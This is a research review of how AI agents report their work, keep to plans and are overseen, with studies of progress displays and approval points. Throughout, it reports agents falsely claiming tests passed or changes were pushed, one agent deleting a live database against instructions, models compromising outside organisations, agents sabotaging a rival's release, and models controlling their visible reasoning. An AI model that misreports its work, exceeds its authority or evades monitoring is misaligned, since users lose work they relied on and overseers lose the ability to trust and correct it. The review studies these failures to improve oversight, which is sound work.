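Suppose the agent says it will read the rounding function behind the invoice error, correct it and run the tests. It reads the function, reads a second file, edits the function and downloads a page of documentation. It then reports that it read the function, corrected it and ran the tests. The report matches the plan, but the agent did not run the tests.

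### Three measures

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich put numbers on such comparisons. They sorted planned steps, logged actions and reported actions into six types, including reading, writing, executing a command and using the network. The example becomes three short sequences:

| Record | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Plan (P) | read, write, execute |
| Log (L) | read, read, write, network |
| Report (R) | read, write, execute |

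Two of the measures use the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of items that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. The LCS of the plan and the log is "read, write", which has length 2. The notation |P| means the number of items in P.

Divergence is the share of the plan that is missing from the log or out of order there:

Div = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P| = 1 − 2/3 = 1/3

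Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to. Each claim can match at most one action, so here the report covers one of the reads and the edit:

Om = 1 − (matched actions) / |L| = 1 − 2/4 = 1/2

Repair compares how well the report fits the plan with how well it fits the log:

Rep = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R| = 3/3 − 2/3 = 1/3

Repair ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive value means the report resembles the plan more than it resembles what the agent did.

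None of these measures counts false claims directly. Omission counts only actions missing from the report, so it doesn't include the agent's claim to have run tests that do not appear in the log. Repair is positive here only because the agent ran no commands at all. If the agent had ended by running a command to search for a file, the log would contain an "execute", and divergence and repair would both be zero even though the claim about the tests would still be false.

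### What the coding sessions contained

The sessions come from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of conversations between coding agents and developers who agreed to let a program log them. The program saves every prompt, reply and tool call and links them to the code the developer eventually keeps. The collection now has almost 18,000 sessions, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used an earlier release with 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls. These developers volunteered and work on public projects, and 83% of the sessions used Claude Code, so the results may not hold for other users or agents.

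Agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of the steps in their stated plans, and the median divergence was 1/3, the same as in the invoice example.

A short report has to omit most actions, so the finding that self-reports refer to only about one action in eleven (9.4% on average) is less serious than it sounds. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so even an honest report with four claims can cover at most 7% of 59 actions. The study also compared the last message of each session with the log of the whole session. SWE-chat sessions contain about 13 user prompts on average, and an agent answering the last one has little reason to describe its work on the earlier ones.

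Asking what a report omits is therefore more useful. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) went through 96 runs by web agents and judged that a user would need only 25% of the steps to check the answer. The rest were mostly loading homepages, scrolling and abandoned searches, which a report can safely leave out. But a step that contributes nothing to the answer can still matter. If the invoice agent emailed a customer while trying an approach it later dropped, the user needs to know about the email, even though it doesn't affect whether the fix works.

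Reports also tended to lean more toward the plan as the agent's actions departed further from it. The median repair was negative when the agent had followed its plan exactly, but it rose with divergence (correlation 0.55) and became positive. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich interpret this as agents describing their work as closer to the plan than it was.

Part of this relationship is built into the formulas. If the log contains the whole plan in order, then everything the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so repair can't be positive. The maximum possible repair rises as the plan and the log diverge. Controlling for the lengths of the three sequences, as the researchers did, doesn't remove this effect. However, the formulas don't force reports to match the plan rather than the log where the two differ, so that tendency may well be real. Its size is hard to judge without a comparison,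 such as how closely reports from unrelated sessions would match the same plans.

Divergence did not predict whether the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. The estimated odds were the same regardless of divergence, but the 95% interval ran from 26% lower to 35% higher, so a moderate effect in either direction is still possible. Later changes are also a rough measure of failure, since developers rewrite sound code to suit their taste and keep code with faults they haven't noticed.

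### Claims without evidence

The researchers also tried to count the claims that the log didn't support, but this failed. They had a language model judge the claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 67% of these claims as supported, but the researchers accepted only 36%, rejecting 37 of the 66 that the model had accepted. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore drew no conclusions from the model's count. The 36% isn't an estimate for reports in general, because they chose the sample to cover each kind of verdict.

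Most of the unsupported claims described an outcome that none of the agent's actions could have produced. One agent wrote that all tests passed when the only commands it had run were text searches through the test files. Another said it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but its log ended with a command that only lists changes. A third claimed to have created a numbered pull request (a proposal to merge code) but had only looked up information about an existing test run.

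Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, give a better estimate of how common the problem is. They annotated 435 reports by hand, one from each session in a random sample from SWE-chat, comparing each report with the session log up to that point. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence.

They examined 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved, 13% misdescribed an action, a number or the result of a check, 12% gave an unsupported or incorrect technical explanation, and 8% credited real work to the wrong place or version. A claim could fall into more than one category. Sorting out such a problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and about 13 minutes of the agent's time. The sample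 began with misreports that Tang and colleagues had collected from developers' complaints, so it overrepresents the kinds that developers notice.

Many of the false claims came with real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to a different branch from the one the pull request used. Another reported that its fix was running in production and healthy, but the version that passed the health check was the previous one, and the new one hadn't started. A check that only looked for a push or a health check in the log would have accepted both reports.

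Agents' admissions of failure seem much more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared the final reports of agents that built or improved other agents with the record of their work. Nine reports were unsupported, and in all nine the agent claimed to have completed the work. In another 21, the agent admitted that the work was incomplete or had failed, and the record contradicted none of these. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a user with little time should spend it checking claims of success.

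Claiming to have run tests without running any may also be less common than the worst examples suggest. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents on tasks that called for new tests. In all 288 steps with readable tool calls, which came from Claude Code and Codex, the agent had run the tests before its final message. The user still has to find out what those tests covered. In one experiment in Gao's *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (2026), all 122 of the agents' verdicts were correct, yet 16 responses misreported the facts and 11 others drew conclusions that weren't justified.

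### Whether agents keep to their own plans

The SWE-chat study could only observe how agents work. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, ran an experiment with three conditions:

- No plan: the agent chooses one action at a time.
- Plan as advice: the agent writes a plan and then works in the same way, with the plan among its instructions.
- Enforced plan: the agent chooses one of four kinds of plan, and software built for that kind controls the order of work.

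The experiments used three models on four benchmarks. ALFWorld simulates household tasks in text, Mind2Web and WebArena involve using websites, and SWE-bench Verified consists of real software bugs.

The table gives the share of runs that kept the plan when it was only advice, as a range across the three models. A run counts as keeping its plan if every step that a program could check appears in the log in the stated order, with any number of extra actions in between.

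| Benchmark | All plans | Under 4 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 53–92% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 62–73% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% | 4–11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 33–48% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% | 0–4% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 66–85% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% | 5–33% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22% to 45% for three of the benchmarks, but the full results go from 12% to 68%. Some of the figures for the longest plans also come from very few runs.

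Longer plans would do worse on this measure even if agents never drifted, because missing a single step counts as failing the whole plan. An agent that carries out each step as planned 80% of the time will fully follow 51% of three-step plans, 21% of seven-step plans and 11% of ten-step plans. The Mind2Web figures roughly fit this pattern. The decline is steeper on ALFWorld, which suggests that agents there did drift from longer plans.

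It is also hard to judge whether a run followed its plan. Two people independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71%, with a kappa of only 0.35 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other, so the percentages in the table are approximate.

Enforcing the plan's structure often made a large difference to success. These are the results on ALFWorld:

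| How the agent worked | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44% | 54% | 11% |
| Plan as advice | 48% | 54% | 15% |
| Enforced: a fixed list of steps | 56% | 55% | 52% |
| Enforced: a list revised after each step | 63% | 66% | 55% |
| Enforced: subgoals divided among workers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Enforced: several plans, best run chosen | 92% | 80% | 50% |

The paper's main result is that DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 48% to 92% with software that has the model write roughly three plans, carries out each from a fresh start, and uses a model to pick the best run. Extra attempts explain only a little of this rise, because running the agent three times without a plan and picking the best run in the same way gave a success rate of 53%. But the 92% is for the best of the four kinds of plan, identified afterwards. When DeepSeek-V4 had to choose the kind of plan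 for each task, it succeeded 72% of the time.

The fixed list best isolates the effect of making an agent do what it said. It improved results by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek-V4, 1 for Qwen and 36 for Gemma, which was by far the weakest of the three without enforcement. For the two stronger models, most of the benefit came from plans that could change, divide the work or compete with one another. Trying several plans is impossible for many real tasks, because some actions, such as emailing a customer, can't be undone.

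### When a departure matters

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) that plans are resources people draw on as they respond to circumstances, and that they don't control what people do. On this view, an agent that departs from its plan isn't necessarily a bad one, though these measures can make it seem so. Suchman also argued that much of the appearance of having followed a plan comes from how people describe their actions afterwards. Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon replied in 1993 that plans do control action and that deviations are exceptions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich consider their results consistent with Suchman's view, since agents routinely departed from their plans and developers were no more likely to change the code when this happened.

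A measure of departure from a plan should allow for sensible changes to it. Divergence doesn't, because the researchers pooled all the plans from a session, so an agent that announces a better approach and follows it is still marked as having abandoned the old steps. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) handles this better by telling its model judge to compare the actions with the revised plan whenever replanning was necessary.

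Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, tested more directly whether departing from a plan leads to failure. They gave agents a standard plan for fixing bugs: find the faulty code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix it and validate the fix. They then varied the plan over 21,120 runs with four models that are now old. Successful runs followed the standard plan more closely than failed ones for two of the models, but there was no clear relationship for the other two. One of these, GPT-5 mini, often skipped the reproducing test on easy bugs and kept closer to the plan on hard ones, as a sensible programmer might.

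Agents also overrode bad instructions. When told to fix the bug before reproducing it, one model usually reproduced it first anyway. Agents solved some bugs only without the plan, because when following it they wrote a faulty test to reproduce the bug and then kept changing the code to pass that test. Yet taking the plan away lowered every model's overall success rate, and repeating it every five steps raised success across the models. So agents sometimes depart from a plan out of good judgment and sometimes because they have lost track of it. A skipped step looks the same in the log either way, so the user also needs the agent's reason.

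The agent should report any departure from the plan that affects something the user relied on when approving it, such as the result, the systems or people the work touches, the cost, or how the agent will check the work. It doesn't need to report smaller changes, such as reading two files instead of one. Suppose the tests won't run because a service is down, and the agent works out three invoices by hand instead. That may be a reasonable substitute, but a user who approved a plan with tests in it will assume that they ran, so the agent should include a sentence in its closing message saying that they didn't.

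If the new step is hard to undo or goes beyond what the user allowed, the agent has to tell the user before taking it, rather than in the closing message. For example, an agent that planned to edit a function and now wants to correct the stored invoices has to tell the user before it changes them.

The interface can show some departures from the plan even if the agent doesn't mention them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest showing users which planned steps have no matching action and which actions have no planned step. In the invoice example, users would see the missing test run and the unplanned download. They can ignore the download and ask about the tests.

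### Linking claims to actions

A more thorough approach is to attach evidence to each claim in the report. For "I edited the rounding function", the evidence is the edit. The edit doesn't support "The totals are now correct", which is a claim about an outcome and needs a link to whatever checked the totals afterward. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend marking any outcome claim that has no such check in the log.

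Some systems create the links as the agent writes. *TRACER* (2026) pairs each sentence with the tool call and the piece of output that support it, and records how they do so. Others create the links from the logs of ordinary agents. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) copies the session's records unchanged, then has a model group them into steps and connect the steps with labelled links, such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can start from a claim in the report, follow its links back to a test run or a file, and open the original record.

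In one of their examples, an agent added a function to a Python library and the tests passed. The agent then checked how the library handles missing data, added a safeguard and a test for it, and ran the tests again. Its final message mentioned only one passing run. LEDGER kept the two runs separate, so a reviewer could see which behaviour each had covered. But a model infers the links, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge can be incomplete or wrong. They demonstrate the system on two sessions but don't measure how often its links are right.

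A link shows that some evidence exists, but that evidence may not be enough to support the claim. The agent that reported a healthy production system could have linked to a real health check, and someone would still have to notice that the check was on the old version. The same applies to an agent in the Yang collection that said a rebuilt plugin should start normally. It had tested the plugin with a stand-in for the real program, which hung when the user tried it.

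Yang and colleagues built a tool, FaithDetector, to make this judgment automatically. It gives GPT-6 Astra the report, the log and a guide to the common kinds of false claim, and has it compare each claim with the evidence. The tool found 87% of the claims that the researchers had labelled unfaithful, and 91% of the claims it flagged were correctly flagged. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct. FaithDetector's results are far better than those of the judge in the SWE-chat study, which used a smaller and older model. However, they measure agreement with the team's own labels, which one author assigned and another verified.

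FaithDetector raised some of the false alarms because it required too much evidence. In one case the agent ran a standard installation command that normally creates a certain file, then reported that the file had been created. FaithDetector flagged the report because the agent had never checked that the file existed. A user who gets many alarms like this may start to ignore the useful ones.

The evidence for a web agent's answer is often a page with a search and filters applied, and an ordinary link loses those settings. HANSEL uses a model to select the pages that the answer depends on, then reopens them as the agent saw them, with the relevant parts highlighted. It selected 86% of the pages that human annotators considered evidence, so it sometimes leaves out a page that the user needs.

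Zhang and colleagues had 14 people check answers with HANSEL and with an ordinary display of the agent's answer, source links and steps. The checks they got right took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it. They also rated their confidence higher with HANSEL, at 6.1 out of 7 compared with 4.8. Their accuracy was 82% with HANSEL and 75% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a study this small. Some participants checked only that the agent had taken the steps they expected, and accepted the answer without looking closely at whether those steps were right.

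## Showing the user what the agent is doing while it works

A display of the agent's progress can help the user notice a problem while the agent is still working. Comparing records afterwards can reveal that the invoice agent never ran its tests, but by then it may have spent an hour on the wrong change. Bansal and colleagues imagine an agent that is planning a trip, works out that a bigger budget would help, and emails the user's boss to ask for a raise. The user could prevent this only by knowing about the email before the agent sent it.

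Watching an agent work saves more time when the agent goes wrong early. Suppose a task takes an hour and the agent goes wrong after five minutes. A user who notices at ten minutes loses five minutes of the agent's work, while one who waits until the end loses 55. If the agent goes wrong after 55 minutes, watching can save five minutes at most. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that people who checked an agent's work partway through saved a lot of time when the error came early and lost a little when it came late.

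A progress display also helps people who have been doing something else. Someone returning to the invoice task needs to know what the agent has changed and decided, and whether it is waiting for an answer.

### What each display shows

| Display | What it can reveal | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Task list with items ticked off | A missing or unexpected item, and roughly how far the agent has got | Whether the agent did the ticked items properly |
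| Description of the current step | The purpose of the step, such as "correcting stored invoices" | Exact values, and anything the agent does beyond the description |
| Live view of a browser or file | The page, account or file the agent is really using | The reason for an action, and work that happens too fast or in the background |
| Screenshots | What was on the screen at one moment, for checking later | Everything between the screenshots or off the screen |
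| Summary | The main changes, for someone who has been away | Whatever the summary leaves out |
| Warning of uncertainty | A guess that the user can correct | Mistakes the agent is confident about |

The agent usually ticks off the items on its own task list, so the list is a self-report with the same weaknesses as the agent's final report. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) tested whether agents could signal their status at set points in a task, such as when they needed information or had finished. Sometimes they left the signal out. Turning on one model's reasoning mode cut these omissions from 36.9% to 20.6%, but cases where its actions diverged from the expected ones rose by slightly more. An interface would be safer if it ticked "run the tests" only when the action log contained a test run.

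The display should have a separate signal for lack of progress, which was the largest category of complaint in the Reddit study. A spinning icon shows only that the agent hasn't stopped, and a scrolling log is hardly better, because an agent that runs the same failing test every two minutes keeps adding to it. The display could count results that bring the goal closer, such as newly passing tests, and show a message such as "12 test runs in 25 minutes, same error each time". This would cause some false alarms, since an agent reading a large project may change nothing for a while, so the signal should prompt the user to look rather than stop the agent automatically.

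### How much to show

Jang and Sundar (2026) argue in *Less Interaction But More Explanation* that agents need to communicate more as they become more autonomous. But people delegate partly to avoid following every step.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, gives an example of how much a user might have to read to check an agent's work. Researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. To produce the two city names, the agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

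Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Ten said they often watched for errors or wrong assumptions, and one had caught an agent looking in the wrong folder. But participants mostly found the agents' traces illegible, and one regularly missed the end of a run despite watching for it.

A summary is quicker to read, but Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that it can hide the point where the decisive action occurred. They also point out that one record rarely suits everyone, because a developer investigating a fault needs the details, while the user needs to know which actions had consequences and what can still be changed. Their audit of 63 public papers and documents about agents found that 37 clearly described a way of recording what the agent did, but only six clearly described where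 someone could stop it. Some systems may have controls that their makers haven't described, but the difference suggests that recording what agents do gets more attention than letting people intervene.

Passi and Singh recommend "actionable, not exhaustive" transparency, which means showing the cues that let a user recognise a failure while there is still time to act. For the invoice task, "the function now returns 19.99 instead of 1999" is more useful than a list of the 40 files the agent has read.

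### How developers oversee agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 and identified four forms of oversight work:

- Control in advance: the developer sets limits and standing instructions, such as a list of things the agent must never delete.
- Joint planning: the developer drafts a plan with the agent, splits the task into small pieces and sometimes writes the crucial bit of code.
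- Real-time monitoring: the developer watches the agent's actions or reasoning, and pauses or stops it if necessary.
- Later review: the developer reads the changes, runs tests and asks for corrections.

They discussed later review most, and real-time monitoring was rare. Most never made a point of looking at the agent's reasoning while it worked. They relied on indirect cues, such as an unusually long run. One noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour an agent "starts doing random things".

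Developers who noticed a problem couldn't always fix it. One found that correcting an agent partway through didn't get it back on track, so they had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. In that case, noticing the problem early avoids wasting time on the rest of the run, but the work already done is still lost.

Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that monitoring was rare because the developers delegated small tasks that agents finished quickly. Agents can now handle much longer tasks, so the finding may no longer hold. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did.

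The developers used four rules of thumb to make later review manageable. One was to treat the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it did. This is risky because agents in experiments by Oota and colleagues often did not carry out all their planned steps. Another was to take passing tests as proof that the code was correct, which is only as reliable as the tests. A third was to skim the changes, summaries and stated reasons for anything odd.

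The last rule was to trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects. This seems the most dangerous of the four, because people who follow it check least carefully where they are least able to spot a mistake. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that "they looked legit". Another developer gave two agents the same prompt and was more confident when they agreed. Agreement is some evidence, but both agents may misread an ambiguous prompt in the same way.

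Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these rules as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair, given how much code the agents produced, but the interviews don't show how many errors the rules let through.

### Whether updates help

*What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026) tested progress updates on 45 people who used an in-car voice assistant while doing a second task. A typical request was to drive to a Mr Bergheim, whose address was in an email, and plan a charging stop if the battery would run low. One version of the assistant announced its planned steps and interim results, such as having found Lukas Bergheim in the contacts. The other gave only the final answer.

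The updates made the assistant seem faster, increased trust and reduced the effort people reported. In interviews, people said they wanted a lot of detail at first and less once the assistant had proved reliable. Hearing the name "Lukas Bergheim" could help a driver catch a mix-up between two contacts, but the reported benefits are about how people experienced the assistant, not how many errors they caught. People may also trust visible work too readily. Pu and colleagues cite earlier research on the "labor illusion", in which signs of effort make people rate a result more highly regardless of its quality.

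Pu and colleagues tested Sidecar, a more selective display in a panel beside the agent's chat. A second model reads the run as it happens and picks out decisions that the user's prompt left open, such as the formula for how many dishes a party needs. It also suggests ideas to explore. Sixteen people made web prototypes or short videos, once with Sidecar and once without.

The median wait for the agent was a little over a minute both with and without Sidecar. People spent 35% of that time on other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13% with it. Six of them noticed decisions they didn't want while the agent was still working. One realised while the agent was building a game that they wanted a different game. Without Sidecar, the same person didn't understand what the agent was doing until they saw the finished interface.

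But people also found the work more demanding with Sidecar (a median rating of 5.0 out of 7, against 2.5 without it). Some decisions were at the wrong level for the person reading them. A designer saw details of an algorithm when she wanted to know where the agent had got its spacing and fonts. Many participants said they paid more attention to the panel than to the code, which is a problem if the panel misses something. The study didn't count errors, so the evidence that Sidecar helps people catch them comes from what participants said.

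### Stepping through a spreadsheet

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) goes further with Pista, a tool inside Microsoft Excel that makes the agent wait for the user at each step. In an earlier trial with eight people, very small steps were tedious and large ones were hard to check. Pista therefore groups minor operations together and pauses when the agent changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps.

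At each pause, Pista shows the user the formula, the cells it reads and changes, and an explanation. If one formula fills 500 cells, Pista shows the formula once instead of highlighting 500 changes. The user can ask a question or correct just that step. If the correction affects later steps, Pista redoes them on a separate branch, so the user can compare the two versions.

Sixteen people each did one task with Pista and another with a version without these features that changed the spreadsheet directly and then summarised its work. Each task had five scored parts and was meant to take no more than 15 minutes. The table gives the averages.

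| Measure | Pista | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the task completed | 53% | 50% |
| Issues detected per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Prompts per session | 3.18 | 4.00 |
| Words per prompt | 12.9 | 27.6 |
| Relevant points when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

Pista most clearly improved people's understanding of the agent's work. After using it, they gave significantly fuller explanations of what the agent had done and why. They also wrote significantly shorter prompts, because they could correct one step without describing the whole task again.

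The evidence on catching errors is weaker. The difference in issues detected is small, and the count includes issues the tool flagged as well as those people spotted. The finished spreadsheets were hardly any better, and in both conditions people completed only about half of the task. One participant trusted Pista more, so they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking, which is worrying given the completion rate.

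Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires users to take part in the work as it happens, not better tools for reviewing it afterwards. The study can't establish this, because it compared Pista with a plain summary, not with a good review tool. It also tested all of Pista's features together, so it doesn't show how much the pauses contributed. The participants were aged 21 to 31, and most were graduate students. Sabouri and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not carry over to longer tasks or less technical users.

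### What monitoring demands of an expert

A good cue can save the user a lot of reading, but someone has to know what the cue should look like. Passi and Singh studied a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had to use video data to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or swinging through the air at each moment. The lead researcher checked such work by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines don't do this, he can see that something has already gone wrong without reading any code.

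Some errors don't show up in the plot. For example, Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs without errors, and the plot still looks plausible.

In another task, the agent had to compare the flies' speed with a light on and off. The accepted method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. The agent used only one fly, whose speeds happened to be close enough to the group's for the answer to pass. The team found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. A display showing "flies analysed: 1" might have exposed it immediately, but only to someone who knew that the analysis should include every fly.

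Steering the agent beforehand takes expertise too. The team debated how much of the method to put in the prompt. With a short prompt, the agent had to fill in the method itself and could make wrong assumptions, but writing a detailed one meant doing much of the scientific thinking for it. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the detailed one cost more to run.

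Passi and Singh conclude that users can intervene effectively only if they know enough about the system, can see the relevant actions and have real control over it. A pause button is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Their evidence on live monitoring is limited because the laboratory examined its agents' runs afterwards. The leg plot is an example of a good cue, but it doesn't measure how well scientists can supervise an agent as it works.

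### Visible reasoning as evidence of the goal

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and some interfaces show the user all or part of it. This can reveal misunderstandings that the action log can't. If the invoice agent writes "nothing else uses this function, so I can return a decimal", the user can see the mistake before the agent edits anything.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring a model's chain of thought for signs that the model intends to misbehave. It also warns that this monitoring will miss some misbehaviour and may not remain possible.

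The agent's stated reasons may be wrong. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues estimated that an agent misstated its reasons about 10% of the time, and it sounded so confident that the errors were hard to spot. The agent may also never state an important assumption. If it hasn't thought of the old programs, it will write nothing about them, so the user has to notice that something is missing.

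Models also increasingly solve hard problems without written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to improvements in the base model, the version trained only to predict text. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

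Models are also getting better at controlling what their reasoning shows. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented it as reassuring that models found this difficult. By December, the UK institute found that models could do it better when asked. Reasoning that looks sound is therefore weaker evidence that the agent has the right goal, though this doesn't mean that an ordinary coding agent is hiding its aims. A user who reads that nothing else uses the function still has good reason to stop the agent, but one who reads that existing programs will still get whole cents should check what the function returns.

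## Deciding which actions need the user's approval

An agent can also wait for the user's approval before it continues. Each of these confirmation points takes some of the user's attention, but leaving one out gives a mistake more time to spread. If the invoice agent asked before opening each file, it would save the user little work, but if it never asked, the user might not learn about the recalculated invoices until a customer complained.

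### How often the agent should stop

*When Should Users Check?* treats this as a scheduling problem. The researchers first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. When the final result looked wrong, people usually went back to the beginning and inspected each step until they found the first bad one. They told the agent how to fix it, then waited while the agent redid the work from there. The researchers' model gives each part of this process a time:

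- C: confirming that the work so far is correct
- D: inspecting one step while looking for the error
- F: telling the agent what to fix
- R: waiting for the agent to redo one step

Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the agent will next stop after step j. The expected time from there to a correct result is:

T(i, j) = C + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [(m − i)D + F + (j − m + 1)R + V(m − 1)]

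The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j where the first error might be. V(k) is the expected time still needed once the user has verified step k, if the agent stops at the best points from then on. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, then P(no error) is p^(j − i) and P(first error at m) is p^(m − i − 1) × (1 − p). A program can find the best schedule by starting at the last step and working backwards.

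Suppose an agent gets each step of a ten-step task right 90% of the time. Confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3 seconds and redoing one takes 10 seconds. The table gives the expected times for four fixed schedules. These times exclude the agent's first attempt at each step. They also exclude F, because the user has to explain each error under every schedule.

| Agent stops after | Confirming | Finding errors | Redoing steps | Total (rounded) |
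|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 10 only | 21 s | 14 s | 61 s | 96 s |
| Steps 5 and 10 | 31 s | 9 s | 33 s | 73 s |
| Steps 4, 7 and 10 | 41 s | 7 s | 24 s | 72 s |
| Every step | 111 s | 3 s | 11 s | 126 s |

Stopping after every step is the worst choice, and two stops are about as good as three. The best schedule also depends heavily on the agent's reliability. If the agent gets 99% of steps right, a single check at the end takes 18 seconds on average and two checks take 25, so the extra check is no longer worthwhile.

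The researchers tested the model on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task once with the model's confirmation points and once with a check only at the end. The confirmation points cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 81% of participants preferred them. They reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Each confirmation was also 38% quicker, since people had fewer steps to think about.

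Six of the seven runs each person supervised contained an error, so the savings would be smaller with a more reliable agent. The runs also lasted only about four minutes, with the participants present throughout. The model leaves out the time an agent sits idle until someone notices its question, which could easily be the largest delay when the user is away. It also assumes that the user spots any error at a confirmation point. In the earlier study of eight people, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials.

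### Which actions to stop for

The model counts only time, so the researchers suggest that future versions might also require a stop before high-stakes actions. To identify those actions, it helps to ask whether the user can undo the action, whether it is part of the task, and whether it affects anyone else. The invoice agent might sort its actions like this:

| Action | Can the user undo it? | Part of the task? | Affects others? | What the agent should do |
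|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the rounding function in a working copy | Yes | Yes | No | Go ahead |
| Tidy an unrelated function | Yes | No | No | Leave it alone and suggest it later |
| Correct the stored invoices | Only with a good backup | Only if the user said so | Yes | Ask, and show some of the changes |
| Email customers about their new totals | No | Only if the user said so | Yes | Ask, and show the text and recipients |
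| Delete the old backups | No | No | Possibly | Leave them alone |

A command's name is a poor guide to its consequences. The same command that deletes a temporary file might delete the only copy of the accounts. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about deciding which actions need approval, and then surveyed 115. They recommend that permission requests include information on whether and how the user can reverse the action.

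Read-only access needs its own limits, because nobody can undo the disclosure once an agent's provider has seen a medical record. This risk is easy to underestimate because reading changes nothing. In the survey, 98% of respondents who answered the permission questions were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, but 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

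### Permission and authority

A user's approval determines what the agent has authority to do, which may be much less than the software permits. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) defines a violation as an action that changes something and that the software allows but the agent's instructions don't assign to it. Organisations normally have this gap between permission and authority, because they grant permissions by role and seldom revise them, while assignments can change every hour. An engineer who restarts another team's service without asking has done something wrong even if the system let them.

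The Replit agent described earlier had the system permissions to delete the live database, but its instructions forbade any changes. Kanchi cites a later case, which Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which Claude models compromised three outside organisations during security evaluations. The models had mistakenly treated every system they could reach as part of the exercise.

Smaller versions of this mistake seem common. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that an agent given access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project had changed others too. Another practitioner refused several requests from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether that approach respected the refusals. A refusal can mean "don't use this command" or "don't attempt this at all", and the researchers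 suggest letting users say which they mean.

The way software presents an action can also make an agent more likely to take it. Kanchi had pairs of agents compete, each responsible for its own software release. The agents always had a tool that could sabotage the other's release, but none used it when the list of suggested actions omitted sabotage. When the list included sabotage and stated the payoff, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sabotaged the other release in all 52 runs. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never interfered in 100 runs across this and a similar setting. However, the reasons they gave were mostly about harm and fairness, and much less often about whose work it was.

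### How often agents exceed their authority

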